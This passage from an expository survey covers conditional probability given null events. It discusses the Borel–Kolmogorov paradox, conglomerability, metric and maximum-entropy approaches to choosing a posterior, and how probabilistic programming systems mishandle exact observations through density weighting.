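Uniform posteriors on the meridians violate this, because every possible longitude lowers the probability of the band within 30 degrees of the equator from 1/2 to 1/3. Every possible longitude also raises the probability of the two caps within 30 degrees of the poles, from about 0.13 to 1/3. (The poles lie on every meridian, so we have to leave them out to get a true partition, but this doesn't affect the numbers.)

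An agent with these posteriors can lose money to the bookmaker who earned 17 cents by trading tickets on the band, and it also expects learning to make it less accurate. We can measure a probability's error as the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the object is in the band and 0 if it isn't. By the agent's own prior, a probability of 1/2 has an expected error of 0.25, and a probability of 1/3 has an expected error of about 0.28. So before measuring the longitude, the agent would prefer not to update on the result. Easwaran has shown more generally that a plan for updating on which member of a partition is true maximises expected accuracy if and only if it is conglomerable over that partition.

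Abandoning the uniform posterior doesn't rescue a conditional probability that depends only on two events. Easwaran's argument runs as follows:

1. Take all the great circles through the poles. Turning the globe about its axis carries any of them to any other, so by symmetry the probability that the object is in the polar caps should be the same given each circle.
2. By conglomerability, that shared probability has to equal the prior probability, about 0.13.
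3. Now pick one of these circles and choose two new poles on it, each 90 degrees from the old ones. The circle also passes through the new poles, so the same reasoning applies to it.
4. The stretches of the circle within 30 degrees of the old poles are the stretches within 30 degrees of the new equator. By the same reasoning, their probability given the circle is 1/2.

P(A given B) can't be both 0.13 and 1/2 for the same A and B. We can let the value also depend on the partition, as Kolmogorov did, or give up conglomerability.

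The contradiction requires symmetry, because Easwaran also describes an asymmetric function that avoids it for meridians. Under the continuum hypothesis and the axiom of choice (two assumptions of set theory), we can order the points on the globe so that only countably many come before any given point. For each great circle, we take its earliest point as a pole and apply the cosine rule. Whichever pair of poles we then choose for a family of meridians, only countably many of the circles through them contain a point that comes before both poles. Those circles together have probability zero, so conglomerability holds. But this works only for families of meridians, and the posterior on each circle depends on an arbitrary ordering that nobody could write down.

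### Accepting the failure

De Finetti thought that conglomerability was too strong a requirement. The lottery over all the whole numbers seems to make sense, and it violates conglomerability without any geometry. Half the numbers are even, so the probability of an even number should be 1/2. But we can divide the whole numbers into triples, each with one odd number and two even ones: 1 with 0 and 2, 3 with 4 and 6, 5 with 8 and 10, and so on. Given any triple, the probability of an even number is 2/3.

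With two independent lotteries, the conflict is more extreme. Consider the event that the first number is larger than the second. If we learn the first number, only finitely many values of the second are smaller, so the event has probability 0. If we learn the second number, all but finitely many values of the first are larger, so the event has probability 1. No prior probability for the event is consistent with both.

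Anyone who accepts such lotteries must also accept that an agent can know in advance which way a piece of evidence will shift its beliefs. But Dubins proved that every finitely additive probability has a full conditional probability that agrees with it, so the agent can update on any event except the impossible one. The agent also always assigns probability 1 to what it has learned, which rules out the improper posteriors that Kolmogorov's rule can produce for the tail events of a coin-tossing sequence.

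They can also question the arguments for conglomerability, by denying that a guaranteed loss shows a flaw in the agent's beliefs or that beliefs should maximise expected accuracy. Easwaran grants that none of these arguments is decisive, but sides with Kolmogorov because scientific evidence comes from experiments, and an experiment already supplies a partition. He compares this to a well-known puzzle in which two of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be executed. C asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names A. If C conditions on "A will be executed", C's chance of surviving rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the guard picks at random when both A and B will die, the correct condition is "the guard named A", and the chance stays at 1/3.

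The comparison shows that an agent needs to know what else it could have learned. But it doesn't fully answer the objection about null events, because the two conditions in the puzzle are different events with positive probability, while the greenhouse agents condition on the same event. For an agent with a known sensor, violating conglomerability over the sensor's own readings still seems the worse problem.

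### Rotations in three dimensions

Giving up conglomerability doesn't guarantee symmetry either. In *Hausdorff Paradox and conditional probabilities*, Pruss (2012) considers a solid ball with a uniform prior, where a region's probability is its share of the volume. Suppose we learn that a point lies on a spherical surface inside the ball, centred on the ball's centre. This is a null event because the surface has no volume. We would expect rotations about the centre to leave the posterior unchanged.

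In the standard theory of volume, every subset of a set with zero volume also has zero volume. Every subset of the surface is therefore an event in the model, and the posterior has to assign each one a probability. Felix Hausdorff showed in 1914 that this is impossible if rotating a subset must leave its probability unchanged. If we remove a countable set of points, we can divide the rest of the surface into three pieces, each of which can be rotated onto either of the others and also onto the other two combined. Each piece would need a probability of 1/3, because all three must be equally probable, and also of 1/2, because it must be as probable as the other two combined. The removed points don't resolve the contradiction, since rotation invariance forces their probability to be zero. Pruss concludes that any conditional probability defined for all non-empty subsets has an unacceptable rotational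 bias.

The argument uses the axiom of choice, and the pieces are so irregular that no formula describes them. A modeller can avoid the argument by assigning probabilities only to ordinary sets, as Rényi's theory permits. Surface area then gives a posterior that rotations don't change. So the objection applies to full conditional probabilities defined on every subset, but not to the family of area, length and number of points.

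*Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries* (2020) shows that a full conditional probability that respects the allowed symmetries in a strong sense exists if and only if the space has no non-empty paradoxical subset. A set is paradoxical if we can cut it into finitely many pieces and use the symmetries to reassemble them into two copies of the original. Symmetries that give the same result in either order, such as shifts along a line or turns about a single axis, never produce such a subset. The result of rotations about different axes depends on their order, and every solid ball is paradoxical under these rotations.

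Even where full conditional probabilities exist, the known existence proofs rely on the axiom of choice or similar principles and don't construct them. Easwaran argues that mathematical structures that depend on the axiom in this way can't matter to what anyone should believe. A programmer would at least have to use a smaller collection of conditions and write an explicit rule for each.

### Which conditional probability?

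A full conditional probability defines the update for every event except the impossible one, and the update depends only on the event. If the two greenhouse agents shared such a function, they would agree about the first bed once both knew that X1 = X2.

The axioms don't determine which posterior they would agree on. We can keep the greenhouse prior and choose any probability distribution on the line X1 = X2 as the posterior given that line. Since the line has probability zero, the choice can't conflict with the multiplication axiom, and by Dubins's theorem we can extend the prior and this posterior together to a full conditional probability. One such function gives the posterior of the agent that measured the difference, another gives that of the agent that measured the ratio, and others give neither. In Kolmogorov's theory, the posterior depends on which quantity the agent measured. Here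 the modeller has to choose the posterior when writing down the function, and needs a reason that the axioms don't supply.

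## Can distances between observations settle the choice?

In both Kolmogorov's theory and Popper's, the prior and the fact that the two greenhouse beds are equally warm are not enough to determine a posterior. Several authors therefore add a metric to the model, a rule that gives the distance between any two outcomes. The agent replaces the null set with all the outcomes within a small distance η of it, applies the ratio formula to this thicker set, and then lets η shrink to zero. The thickness is the same everywhere along the set, so the modeller doesn't have to write the set as an equation.

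### An even thickness

Mosegaard and Tarantola (2000), in *Probabilistic Approach to Inverse Problems*, use distances to define conditional probability for use in geophysics. Let C be a part of the null set A. They take all the points within η of A and find the share of their probability that belongs to points whose nearest point on A is in C. The probability of C given A is the limit of this share as η goes to zero.

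They accept that a region can shrink to a curve in infinitely many ways, but hold that only an even thickness gives an intrinsic definition. On the globe, an even thickness leads to a uniform posterior on every great circle, and they call the cosine answer for a meridian a "wrong result". They think Kolmogorov ignored the fact that the surface of a sphere has a distance defined on it.

The right distance is less obvious for many quantities. An engineer can describe a material by its resistivity or by its conductivity, which is 1 divided by the resistivity, but two pairs of samples that differ equally in resistivity can differ unequally in conductivity. Mosegaard and Tarantola measure the distance between two samples by the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio of their resistivities. This distance stays the same if conductivities replace resistivities or if the units change. They recommend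 the same rule for the speeds of seismic waves.

We can try the logarithmic distance on Zhao and colleagues' example, in which the seismic velocity v1 is twice v2. A strip of even width on a plot of the logarithms has a width proportional to v1 on a plot of the velocities. The posterior density of v1 is therefore proportional to v1, and the probability that v1 is above 2 km/s is 0.43. The earlier calculations gave 0.33 with velocities and 0.52 with slownesses, but the logarithmic distance gives 0.43 with either.

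Yan and colleagues object that Mosegaard and Tarantola never make the construction rigorous. They also dispute the claim that it is invariant under any change of variables, because right angles on one plot needn't be right angles on another. The invariance does hold if the modeller converts the rule for distance along with the variables, as Mosegaard and Tarantola's formulas do. It fails if the modeller measures straight-line distances on each plot separately, which is why the difference and the ratio of the bed temperatures gave different answers. Mosegaard and Tarantola also postulate that a region with no volume always has probability zero. Yan and colleagues are clearly right to object to this, because a meter that sticks at one value gives that single point a positive probability.

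### Bungert and Wacker's formula

Bungert and Wacker give a rigorous version for ordinary Euclidean space. They use the Hausdorff measure, which generalises length and area to sets of any dimension. If the prior has density f and M is a curve, the probability of a part C of the curve is

P(C given M) = (integral of f over C) / (integral of f over M),

where both integrals are taken with respect to length. For a surface, area replaces length. This agrees with the weighted family of area, length and number of points, so for the two beds it gives 0.52, the answer from the difference.

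Bungert and Wacker call this posterior canonical because it depends only on the prior and the geometry of the space. But to use the canonical formula, an agent whose instrument measures the ratio would seemingly have to ignore that measurement and behave as if it had measured the difference, which Bungert and Wacker admit looks "strange or even wrong".

They solve this by changing the coordinates. A real instrument measures the ratio only to within some margin, so they treat the first temperature and the ratio as the fundamental coordinates and measure lengths on a plot of those two. The canonical formula then gives 0.22, the answer from the ratio. They prove that whenever the coordinates are the unknown quantity and the reading, the canonical posterior is the one from the density formula.

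So the formula never has to contradict a measurement, but only because the modeller chooses the coordinates after asking what the instrument measured. Bungert and Wacker keep the original coordinates for cases where someone conditions on a set without a measurement. In those cases it is harder to justify treating one coordinate system as fundamental.

### The smallest change to the prior

Trésor and Lukashchuk start from a general principle about updating, the maximum entropy principle. An agent that learns a constraint should adopt the distribution that satisfies it and has the smallest relative entropy to the prior. The relative entropy of a distribution μ to a prior ν is

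H(μ, ν) = the average, under μ, of log(density of μ / density of ν).

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if μ gives positive probability to anything that has probability zero under ν.

For an event with positive probability, this principle gives the ratio formula. If the constraint is that B has probability 1, the best distribution is the prior restricted to B and scaled up, and its relative entropy is log(1/P(B)). The greenhouse sensor's "cold" had a probability of 0.115, so its relative entropy is about 2.16. Rarer events give larger values. For a null event, every distribution that satisfies the constraint has infinite relative entropy, so the principle cannot select one.

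Trésor and Lukashchuk therefore relax the constraint. Write d(x, A) for the distance from a point x to the nearest point of the null set A. They look for the distribution μ that

minimises H(μ, ν), provided that the average of d(x, A)² under μ is at most σ².

(They cap the distance at some maximum, and prove that the cap has no effect on the final answer.) The problem has exactly one solution,

density of μ at x ∝ exp(−a · d(x, A)²) × prior density at x,

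where the number a is chosen to make the average squared distance equal to σ².

A short calculation shows why. Call this solution μₐ, and let Z be the total of the right-hand side before rescaling. For any distribution μ with finite relative entropy, the definition gives

H(μ, ν) = H(μ, μₐ) − a × (average of d² under μ) − log Z.

If μ satisfies the constraint, the average is at most σ², so H(μ, ν) is at least −aσ² − log Z. This bound is the relative entropy of μₐ. Any other distribution μ that satisfies the constraint has a larger relative entropy, because H(μ, μₐ) is then positive.

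As σ shrinks to zero, a grows without bound and the distribution concentrates around A. If the distribution approaches a limit, Trésor and Lukashchuk define that limit as the posterior. On the greenhouse plot, a point's distance from the diagonal is |X1 − X2|/√2. When σ is half a degree, a is 1.5 and the probability that the first bed is within half a degree of its target is 0.47. When σ is a tenth of a degree, a is 49.5 and the probability is 0.52, which matches the limit to two decimal places.

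Their theorem on when the limit exists also shows that it equals the limit from an even thickness. So the three proposals give the same posterior on smooth curves and surfaces if they use the same metric. The maximum entropy principle provides a justification and also makes computation easier, because μₐ has a positive density wherever the prior does and standard sampling programs can work with it. Trésor and Lukashchuk do not determine how large the parameter a must be for a given accuracy.

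The construction agrees with established formulas in cases where they are uncontroversial. It gives the ratio formula for closed events with positive probability, and the density formula for an exact reading when the model has continuous densities and straight-line distances.

An isometry is a relabelling of the outcomes that leaves every distance unchanged. Trésor and Lukashchuk also prove that if a modeller relabels the outcomes by an isometry and carries the prior along, the posterior carries over too. A rotation of the globe is an isometry for distances along the surface, and it preserves the uniform prior, so the posterior must be the same on every great circle. Replacing the second bed's temperature by the ratio is not an isometry if the modeller measures straight-line distances on both plots, so the two posteriors can differ.

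### Two metrics on the globe

Both classic answers for the meridian come out of this construction, from the same uniform prior. Take a globe of radius 1 and a point near the meridian at longitude 0, with latitude φ and a small longitude θ. Along the surface, its distance from the meridian is about |θ| cos φ. On a flat map that plots latitude against longitude at one scale, the distance is |θ|. The uniform prior has a density proportional to cos φ on that map, so the densities before the limit are proportional to

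exp(−aθ² cos² φ) cos φ for distances along the surface, and

exp(−aθ²) cos φ for distances on the map.

We integrate over θ to find the density of the latitude φ. With surface distances, the bell curve in θ has a width proportional to 1/cos φ, which cancels the factor of cos φ and leaves a uniform posterior. With map distances, the bell curve has the same width at every latitude, so the posterior is proportional to cos φ. For the equator, both metrics give a uniform posterior.

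Trésor and Lukashchuk conclude that which answer is correct depends on the measurement process. They hold that the uniform answer is correct if the error in locating the object is constant in distance along the ground, and that the cosine answer is correct if the error is constant in distance on the chart.

### A test with rotations

They test this idea in a simulation where the instrument's geometry is known. An object has a random orientation, described by its yaw (its compass direction), its pitch (its angle above or below the horizontal) and its roll. All orientations are equally likely, so the probability density of the pitch is proportional to the cosine of the pitch. A sensor gives a noisy reading of the whole orientation. A second instrument compares the yaw with a randomly chosen target and accepts the trial only if the two agree to within 0.29 degrees. The task is to infer the pitch,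 assuming that the yaw exactly equals the target.

Trésor and Lukashchuk run the simulation with two versions of the second instrument. One measures the angle in space between the object's axis and the vertical half-plane in the target direction, as a camera might. The other measures the numerical difference between the two yaw angles, as an encoder on a vertical axle would. Two analysts, who differ only in their metric, study each version. The analyst who uses angles in space starts from a uniform density for the pitch, and the one who uses numerical differences starts from a cosine density. Each combines their starting density with the sensor's reading and reports an interval that should contain the true pitch 90% of the time.

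They ran 2,000 trials at each of seven noise levels, from 3 to 150 degrees. Only the analyst whose metric matched the second instrument was calibrated, meaning that about 90% of that analyst's intervals contained the true pitch. At low noise the two analysts agreed, because the sensor narrowed the pitch to a range in which the cosine hardly changes. Their results diverged as the noise grew. Changing the tolerance to 0.1 or 1 degree made no noticeable difference.

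To see how much the wrong metric can matter, suppose the sensor gives no information. The analyst who uses the cosine then reports a 90% interval of −64 to 64 degrees. This is overconfident if the instrument measures angles in space, because the accepted pitches are then uniform and only 71% of them fall in the interval. The analyst who uses the uniform density reports −81 to 81 degrees, which is too cautious if the instrument is an encoder, because the interval then contains 99% of the accepted pitches.

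The result follows from the design of the simulation. Being within 0.29 degrees of the target has positive probability, so the ratio formula already determines the right answer, and the matching metric approximates it. The experiment is useful for measuring how much worse the results are with the wrong metric.

It also depends on the second instrument rejecting trials. An object that points almost straight up is close to every vertical half-plane, so the camera-like instrument accepts it for almost any target. This makes steep pitches more common among the accepted trials, which exactly offsets their rarity in the prior.

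Suppose instead that the camera reports a yaw on every trial, with the same error in space, even when the object points almost straight up and the reported yaw is nearly random. If the camera works equally well in every compass direction, its reports are spread evenly around the compass at every pitch. The report is then independent of the pitch, so the analyst should use the cosine.

The same applies to Trésor and Lukashchuk's conclusion about the globe. A detector that fires when the object is within 100 metres of one chosen meridian supports the uniform answer, but an instrument that always reports a longitude, with an error of about 100 metres on the ground, supports the cosine answer. In the formula, exp(−a · d²) can serve as the probability that a detector fires. For an instrument that reports a value, the probabilities of all its possible reports must add up to 1 at each latitude,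 which restores the missing factor of cos φ. To choose a metric, a modeller therefore needs to know whether the instrument detects the object near one meridian or always reports a longitude, as well as how its error varies from place to place.

### A test with old lava

The other experiment uses real data for which nobody knows the right metric. When lava cools, it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. Some rocks acquire a second magnetisation later. As a laboratory removes such a rock's magnetisation in steps, the measured direction moves within a plane, so geologists know only that the original direction lies on a certain great circle. Other rocks from the same site give a full direction.

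Trésor and Lukashchuk compare three metrics: distance along the sphere, distance on a flat chart of angles, and a metric estimated from the scatter of directions at each site. They hold out one full direction at a time, fit the prior to the other directions at the site, condition on a great circle from the same site, and score the posterior by how well it predicts the held-out direction. The data set has 502 measurements from 46 sites, but only 11 sites have enough of both kinds of rock. Those 11 sites provide 17 great circles and 76 predictions.

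The score is the negative logarithm of the predictive density, so lower is better. The average score for the two curved metrics was 0.023 lower than the score for the flat one, which corresponds to a density about 2% higher at the held-out direction. The curved metrics did better at 7 of the 11 sites.

This is very weak evidence. A fair coin lands heads at least 7 times in 11 tosses about 27% of the time. Also, 0.022 of the 0.023 average difference comes from one site, where the curved metrics did better by 0.246. Across the other ten sites, the average difference is about 0.001 or less.

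The comparison between the two curved metrics has the same problem. The estimated metric beat distance along the sphere by 0.238 at the two sites with widely scattered directions, and did slightly worse on average at the other nine. One of the 11 sites had only two directions left to estimate the scatter from, so one of the two variances came out as zero and Trésor and Lukashchuk had to replace it with a tiny positive number. They say the data set is too small to support a general statement. The comparison does show that modellers can score metrics the same way they score other parts of a model.

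### Does a metric remove the arbitrariness?

Yan and colleagues reject the geometric approach as a basis for statistics. They hold that an event should have a meaning in probability theory without being placed in a Euclidean space. The ratio formula supports them, since it works for diseases and coin tosses without any notion of distance.

Trésor and Lukashchuk answer that the metric is part of the model, like the prior, and describes what is being measured and with which instrument. It doesn't have to be Euclidean, and researchers already define distances between things that are quite unlike points in space, such as text documents. Borel gave an early version of this reply when he asked how an astronomer would measure a longitude. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* notes that Borel's demand for regions with positive probability brings topological ideas (ideas about nearness)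 back into probability theory.

The reply is reasonable, but a metric adds little when the instrument is known. If a detector has a known tolerance, the modeller can apply the ratio formula directly. If a sensor reports a value, the other readings it could have given already determine the posterior almost everywhere, so any metric the modeller picks has to reproduce that posterior. An agent that measures longitude but updates using distances along the ground can lose money to the bookmaker.

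Uniqueness doesn't narrow the choice much either, because Trésor and Lukashchuk prove that the posterior is unique only for a given metric. If we stretch all distances at right angles to a curve by a factor s(x) that varies along it, the posterior density becomes proportional to f(x)/s(x). A modeller therefore has as much freedom in choosing the metric as in choosing the equation for the set.

Using a metric changes the kind of reason the modeller has to give. Nothing in the greenhouse shows whether (X1 − X2) exp(−6 X1) = 0 is a good way to write that two beds are equally warm. But a metric that stands for a detector's tolerance is a claim about the detector, and an engineer can test it by placing objects at known distances from a meridian, at several latitudes, and recording how often the detector fires. Trésor and Lukashchuk acknowledge that their method makes the choice explicit without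 removing it.

This kind of test isn't available when a scientist imposes an exact law, such as the equality of two wave speeds, because there is no detector whose tolerance could be measured. Mosegaard and Curtis require that the result of imposing such a law not depend on the mathematical description, which they call the principle of covariance. A metric satisfies this principle if it counts as part of the physics, and the logarithmic distance treats velocity and slowness alike. But a modeller who starts with a single speed, as Yan and colleagues recommend, could choose the same density for that speed directly and defend the choice by the same symmetry.

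In that situation the only check is prediction, as with the lava. Predictions about points on the curve depend on f(x)/s(x), so a poor score can come from a wrong prior or a wrong metric. To tell which is wrong, the modeller needs data that test the prior away from the curve, such as the full directions from neighbouring rocks.

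## What goes wrong when a program conditions on exact values?

A modeller working by hand can stop at each null event and ask which measurement produced it, but an agent that updates many times a second needs software, which applies the same rule every time. Designers can write such an agent's world model as a probabilistic program, which simulates the world by sampling hidden variables at random and uses "observe" statements to record what the sensors reported. General-purpose software then computes the posterior. Most of this software replaces the probabilities in the ratio formula with densities, and for some programs this gives the wrong answer even though the ratio formula would have given the right one.

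### Weighting runs by density

*Probabilistic Programming with Exact Conditions* (Stein and Staton, 2023) gives a simple example. A program samples a quantity from a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 10. An instrument whose error has a standard deviation of 5 measures the quantity as 40.

The obvious method is to simulate the instrument too, run the program many times, and keep the runs in which the simulated reading matches the real one. This works for dice, but here it would reject every run because a simulated reading of exactly 40 has probability zero.

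The software therefore keeps every run but gives it a weight, which starts at 1. Each observe statement multiplies the weight by the density of the reading given the values sampled so far, or by its probability if the observed quantity is discrete. A run that sampled 41 gets a much larger weight than one that sampled 70. The weighted average over many runs approaches 42, the correct posterior mean. Saad lists Stan, Pyro, PyMC and Gen among the major systems that work with densities this way.

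As with the thermometer, changing units doesn't change the result here, because it multiplies every weight by the same number. But programs can also branch, and then different runs may execute different observe statements.

### Metres and centimetres

Jacobs (2021), in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, describes a program with three steps:

1. Sample a person's height from a bell curve centred on 1.7 m, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m.
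2. Toss a fair coin.
3. If it lands heads, observe that a measurement with a standard error of 0.1 m gives exactly 2.0 m. If it lands tails, observe nothing.

Jacobs ran it five times in a language called Anglican, with 10,000 samples each time, and got mean heights between 1.806 and 1.823 m. After converting every length in the program to centimetres, Jacobs got means between 169.4 and 171.5 cm.

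The software is adding numbers with different units. Runs with tails keep their weight of 1, which has no unit, while runs with heads are weighted by a density, which is measured per metre or per centimetre. The mean height is about 1.99 m in the heads runs and 1.70 m in the tails runs, and the choice of unit affects how much each group counts.

| Unit | Average weight of a heads run | Weight of a tails run | Mean height |
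|---|---|---|---|
| kilometres | 658 | 1 | 1.99 m |
| metres | 0.658 | 1 | 1.81 m |
| centimetres | 0.00658 | 1 | 1.70 m |

The ratio formula gives the right answer because the program's condition, "tails, or heads and a measurement of exactly 2.0 m", has probability 1/2. All of that probability comes from tails, so the posterior mean is 1.7 m.

This may not be the answer the programmer wanted. An agent that has a measurement knows that the coin landed heads and should expect a height of 1.99 m. The program describes an agent that learns only that either nobody measured the height or the measurement was exactly 2.0 m. The figure of 1.81 m is wrong for both agents.

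In another of Jacobs's programs, the coin determines whether the program observes a height of 2.0 m or a weight of 90 kg. The prior for the weight is centred on 70 kg with a standard deviation of 30 kg, and the scales have a standard error of 5 kg. The observation in each branch now has probability zero, and the software adds densities per metre to densities per kilogram. Density weighting therefore gives a probability of 0.98 that the program measured the height if heights are in metres, but 0.38 if they are in centimetres.

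The third kind of anomaly can occur in a program without branches. Suppose two sound levels in decibels follow bell curves centred on 10 and 15, both with a standard deviation of 5, and a program observes that they are equal. Density weighting gives the shared level a mean of 12.5. If the program observes that the exponentials of the levels are equal, which Jacobs treats as the energies of the sounds, density weighting gives the shared level a mean of 0. As with the two greenhouse beds, the answer changes because the software conditions on a difference of zero on whichever scale the programmer used.

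Jacobs doesn't think these anomalies make the software unusable, since programmers can avoid the programs that cause them, and languages such as Stan don't allow random branching. Programmers' caution is harder to rely on when a language model writes the world models, as in Six and colleagues' work.

### A probability against a density

The same mistake can occur without any change of units. In one of Saad's examples, a fair coin selects one of two sources. The first produces a number from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent observes exactly 1.

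This observation has probability 1/4, and all of it comes from the second source, because the first has probability zero of producing exactly 1. The ratio formula therefore gives the second source a probability of 1. Density weighting multiplies runs with the first source by a density of 1, and runs with the second by a probability of 1/2. The second source gets

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

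Saad explains the error in terms of base measures, which are ways of measuring the size of a set of readings. A density is always relative to a base measure. The first source's density is relative to length, while the second source's probabilities are relative to the number of points. To compare them, we need one measure for both, such as length plus one extra unit for each of the points 0 and 1. Relative to this measure, the first source's density at 1 has to be zero, so a reading of 1 favors the second source.

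The right measure depends on what all the branches can produce, so software can't find it by examining them one at a time. The problem is common in practice. Wu, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming* that readings from thermometers, weighing scales and pressure gauges that stop at the end of their range mix probabilities with densities.

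### Widths and infinitesimal weights

Wu and colleagues' own example concerns a student with a grade average of exactly 4. American averages run from 0 to 4 and Indian ones from 0 to 10. In each country, 1% of students have exactly the top mark and the rest follow a uniform distribution. If both nationalities are equally likely beforehand, the student must be American, but density weighting gives a probability of 0.91 that the student is Indian. (Certainty depends on the average being exact. If the university rounds to one decimal place, the ratio formula gives the American only 0.69.)

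Along with each run's weight, Wu and colleagues' algorithm records how many times the software multiplied by a density instead of a probability. At the end it discards runs with a weight of zero and, from the rest, keeps only those with the lowest count. Wu and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct posterior expectation. The method also corrects Jacobs's first program, where tails runs have a count of 0 and heads runs have a count of 1. It doesn't help with the program that observes either a height or a weight, because every run of that program has a count of 1.

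Jacobs goes further and requires every continuous observe statement to specify an interval. The software multiplies the weight by the probability of that interval, which has no units. For an exact reading, the programmer specifies a width of w × ε, where w is an ordinary width, such as 1 m, and ε is an infinitesimal. The software then multiplies the weight by the density times wε. Weights now have the form rεⁿ, and they obey three rules:

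- rεⁿ + sεᵏ is (r + s)εⁿ if n = k. Otherwise it is the term with the smaller exponent.
- rεⁿ × sεᵏ = (r × s)εⁿ⁺ᵏ.
- rεⁿ / sεᵏ = (r/s)εⁿ⁻ᵏ, provided that s isn't zero.

In the first program, a heads run has an average weight of 0.658ε and a tails run has a weight of 1, so the heads runs disappear from the sums, leaving a mean of 1.7 m. Switching to centimetres divides the density by 100 and multiplies the width by 100, so the weights stay the same. For the two sounds, an interval of width ε around a level x becomes one of width exp(x) × ε around exp(x), and both versions of the program give a mean of 12.5.

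Jacobs proves that if a calculation with these rules never divides by zero, its result matches the limit for ordinary intervals as they shrink. The rules can introduce a division by zero, however. The expression x²/((x + x²) − x) equals 1 for every x above zero, but with ε in place of x, the addition drops the ε² and the denominator becomes zero. The addition rule can also mishandle rejected runs, which have zero weight. Taken literally, it makes 0ε⁰ + 5ε¹ equal 0ε⁰, so one rejected run could erase the weight of every run that contains an exact reading. Software has to discard runs with zero weight before adding, as Wu and colleagues' algorithm does.

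If every run passes through the same observe statements with the same fixed widths, the factors of wε cancel and the answers do not change. Jacobs implemented the method in the programming language Julia. *Declarative Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (Zuidberg Dos Martires, De Raedt and Kimmig, 2023) uses infinitesimals in a similar way in a language based on logical rules.

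### Observing a square

Density weighting fails for the power meter from earlier, which read X² = 4 for a hidden current X. Sampling the current fixes the power, so a run gets a weight of 1 if the current is exactly 2 or −2 and 0 otherwise. With probability 1, every run gets a weight of 0.

If we try to repair the formula by hand, dividing the density of the current by the density of the power, each of the two currents gets a "probability" of 2, because we have left out the gradient of x². The gradient has a size of 4 at both points, and dividing by it gives the correct answer of 1/2 for each.

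Programmers often avoid the problem by adding artificial noise. For instance, they might treat the 4 as a draw from a bell curve centred on X² with a standard deviation of 0.001. Saad objects that this changes the model. Jacobs's method doesn't handle the square directly, because it requires one-to-one transformations.

Some earlier systems allowed exact conditions. In 2017 Chung-chieh Shan and Norman Ramsey described a method for the language Hakaru that derives the posterior by symbolic algebra. Jacobs notes that it allows only one condition, at the end of a program, such as x + y − 8 = 0, and that the answer can change if the programmer rewrites it as an equivalent equation.

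*Compositional Semantics for Probabilistic Programs with Exact Conditioning* (Stein and Staton, 2021) introduced an exact-equality statement for programs that use bell curves. A yes-or-no test of equality would reject every run, but after this statement a programmer can replace either side with the other. The theory covers finite distributions and bell curves with linear relationships. Linear equations have gradients of constant length, so the conflict between the difference and the ratio of the greenhouse temperatures can't arise.

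Saad's paper of October 2026 covers a much wider class of programs, including ones with loops, branches and mixtures of discrete and continuous variables. Each path through the program ends by returning the quantity that the sensor measures, and the program has one observe statement, which gives the sensor's reading z. For a run x that returns z, the rule is

posterior density of x ∝ prior density of x × r / J(x).

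Here J(x) extends the length of the gradient to sensors that return several numbers. It measures how much the sensor's output stretches when the hidden variables change. A path's rank is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary continuously. If a path has rank m, the probability that its output falls within ε of a typical reading is roughly proportional to εᵐ. So the factor r is 1 for the paths with the lowest rank among those that can produce z, and 0 for all others.

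In the example with two sources, the uniform source has rank 1 and the other has rank 0, so the other gets probability 1. For the power meter, both currents lie on a path of rank 1 and have the same J, so each gets probability 1/2.

The rule gives a formula for the disintegration of the program's distribution, meaning its conditional distribution given each exact reading, except on a set of readings with probability zero. It assumes that on each path through the program, the output is a smooth function of the continuous variables and its derivative has constant rank. The derivative of the square has rank 1 except at zero, where it is zero, so a model that gives positive probability to a current of exactly zero needs a separate path for that case.

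Saad presents a mathematical theory but didn't build a language that uses it. Software would have to calculate the ranks and generate runs that return exactly z, and there is no default way to generate such runs for a complicated sensor. The task is easier if the sensor reports some of the sampled variables. The software can then fix those variables at their observed values and estimate the lowest rank from the runs generated so far, much as Wu and colleagues' algorithm does. Saad proves that the resulting estimates converge to the right answer.

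### Do shrinking intervals give a posterior?

Saad also has a general objection to Jacobs's use of limits. Take a sequence of events E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, each inside the one before. Each has positive probability, and together they shrink to a null event E. Suppose that for every event A, the probability of A given Eₙ approaches a limit as n grows, and that these limits form a probability distribution ν. Saad derives a contradiction:

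1. E has probability zero, so its probability given any Eₙ is also zero. Therefore ν(E) = 0.
2. Fix some k. All later events in the sequence lie inside Eₖ, so the probability of Eₖ given each of them is 1. Therefore ν(Eₖ) = 1, whatever k is.
3. The events Eₖ shrink to E. In a countably additive distribution, the probability of E must then be the limit of the probabilities of the Eₖ. Therefore ν(E) = 1.

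The proof is correct. It refutes an argument by M. M. Rao, who assumed that the limit exists for every event and concluded that the limits form a distribution. There is always some event for which the limit doesn't exist. For example, suppose a number is distributed uniformly between −e and e, and let e shrink to zero. Let A be the event that the number's distance from 0 is between 0.1 and 1, or between 0.001 and 0.01, and so on, skipping every second tenfold range. The probability of A is about 0.91 when e is 1, 0.09 when e is 0.1, and 0.91 again when e is 0.01. It keeps alternating as e shrinks, so it has no limit.

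But a sequence of distributions can have a limit without converging on every event. Mathematicians usually use the weak limit, which requires only that the average of every bounded continuous function converges. As e shrinks, the average of such a function between −e and e approaches its value at 0. The weak limit is therefore a distribution with all its probability at 0, even though the event "exactly 0" had probability zero at every stage. The strip and the wedge for the two greenhouse beds have weak limits too. Saad accepts this, and cites Johann Pfanzagl's 1979 result that, for a fixed measurement, weak limits give a correct posterior at almost every reading.

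Saad's description of Jacobs's limits as "a collection of isolated numbers" therefore seems too strong. If a weak limit exists, the limiting probabilities of ordinary events, such as the first bed being within half a degree of its target, all come from a single distribution. The proof also requires E itself to be one of the events. In Jacobs's program with a height and a weight, E is about the readings, and both instruments are noisy. If we ask only about the person's true height and weight, the probability of every event converges, and the limits form a distribution.

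Another of Saad's objections is stronger. Conditions like "the program measured a height of 2.0 m or a weight of 90 kg" that differ only in the height can't be the possible results of a single measurement. Two different results of one measurement can't both occur, but this condition and "the program measured a height of 1.0 m or a weight of 90 kg" both hold when the program measured a weight of 90 kg.

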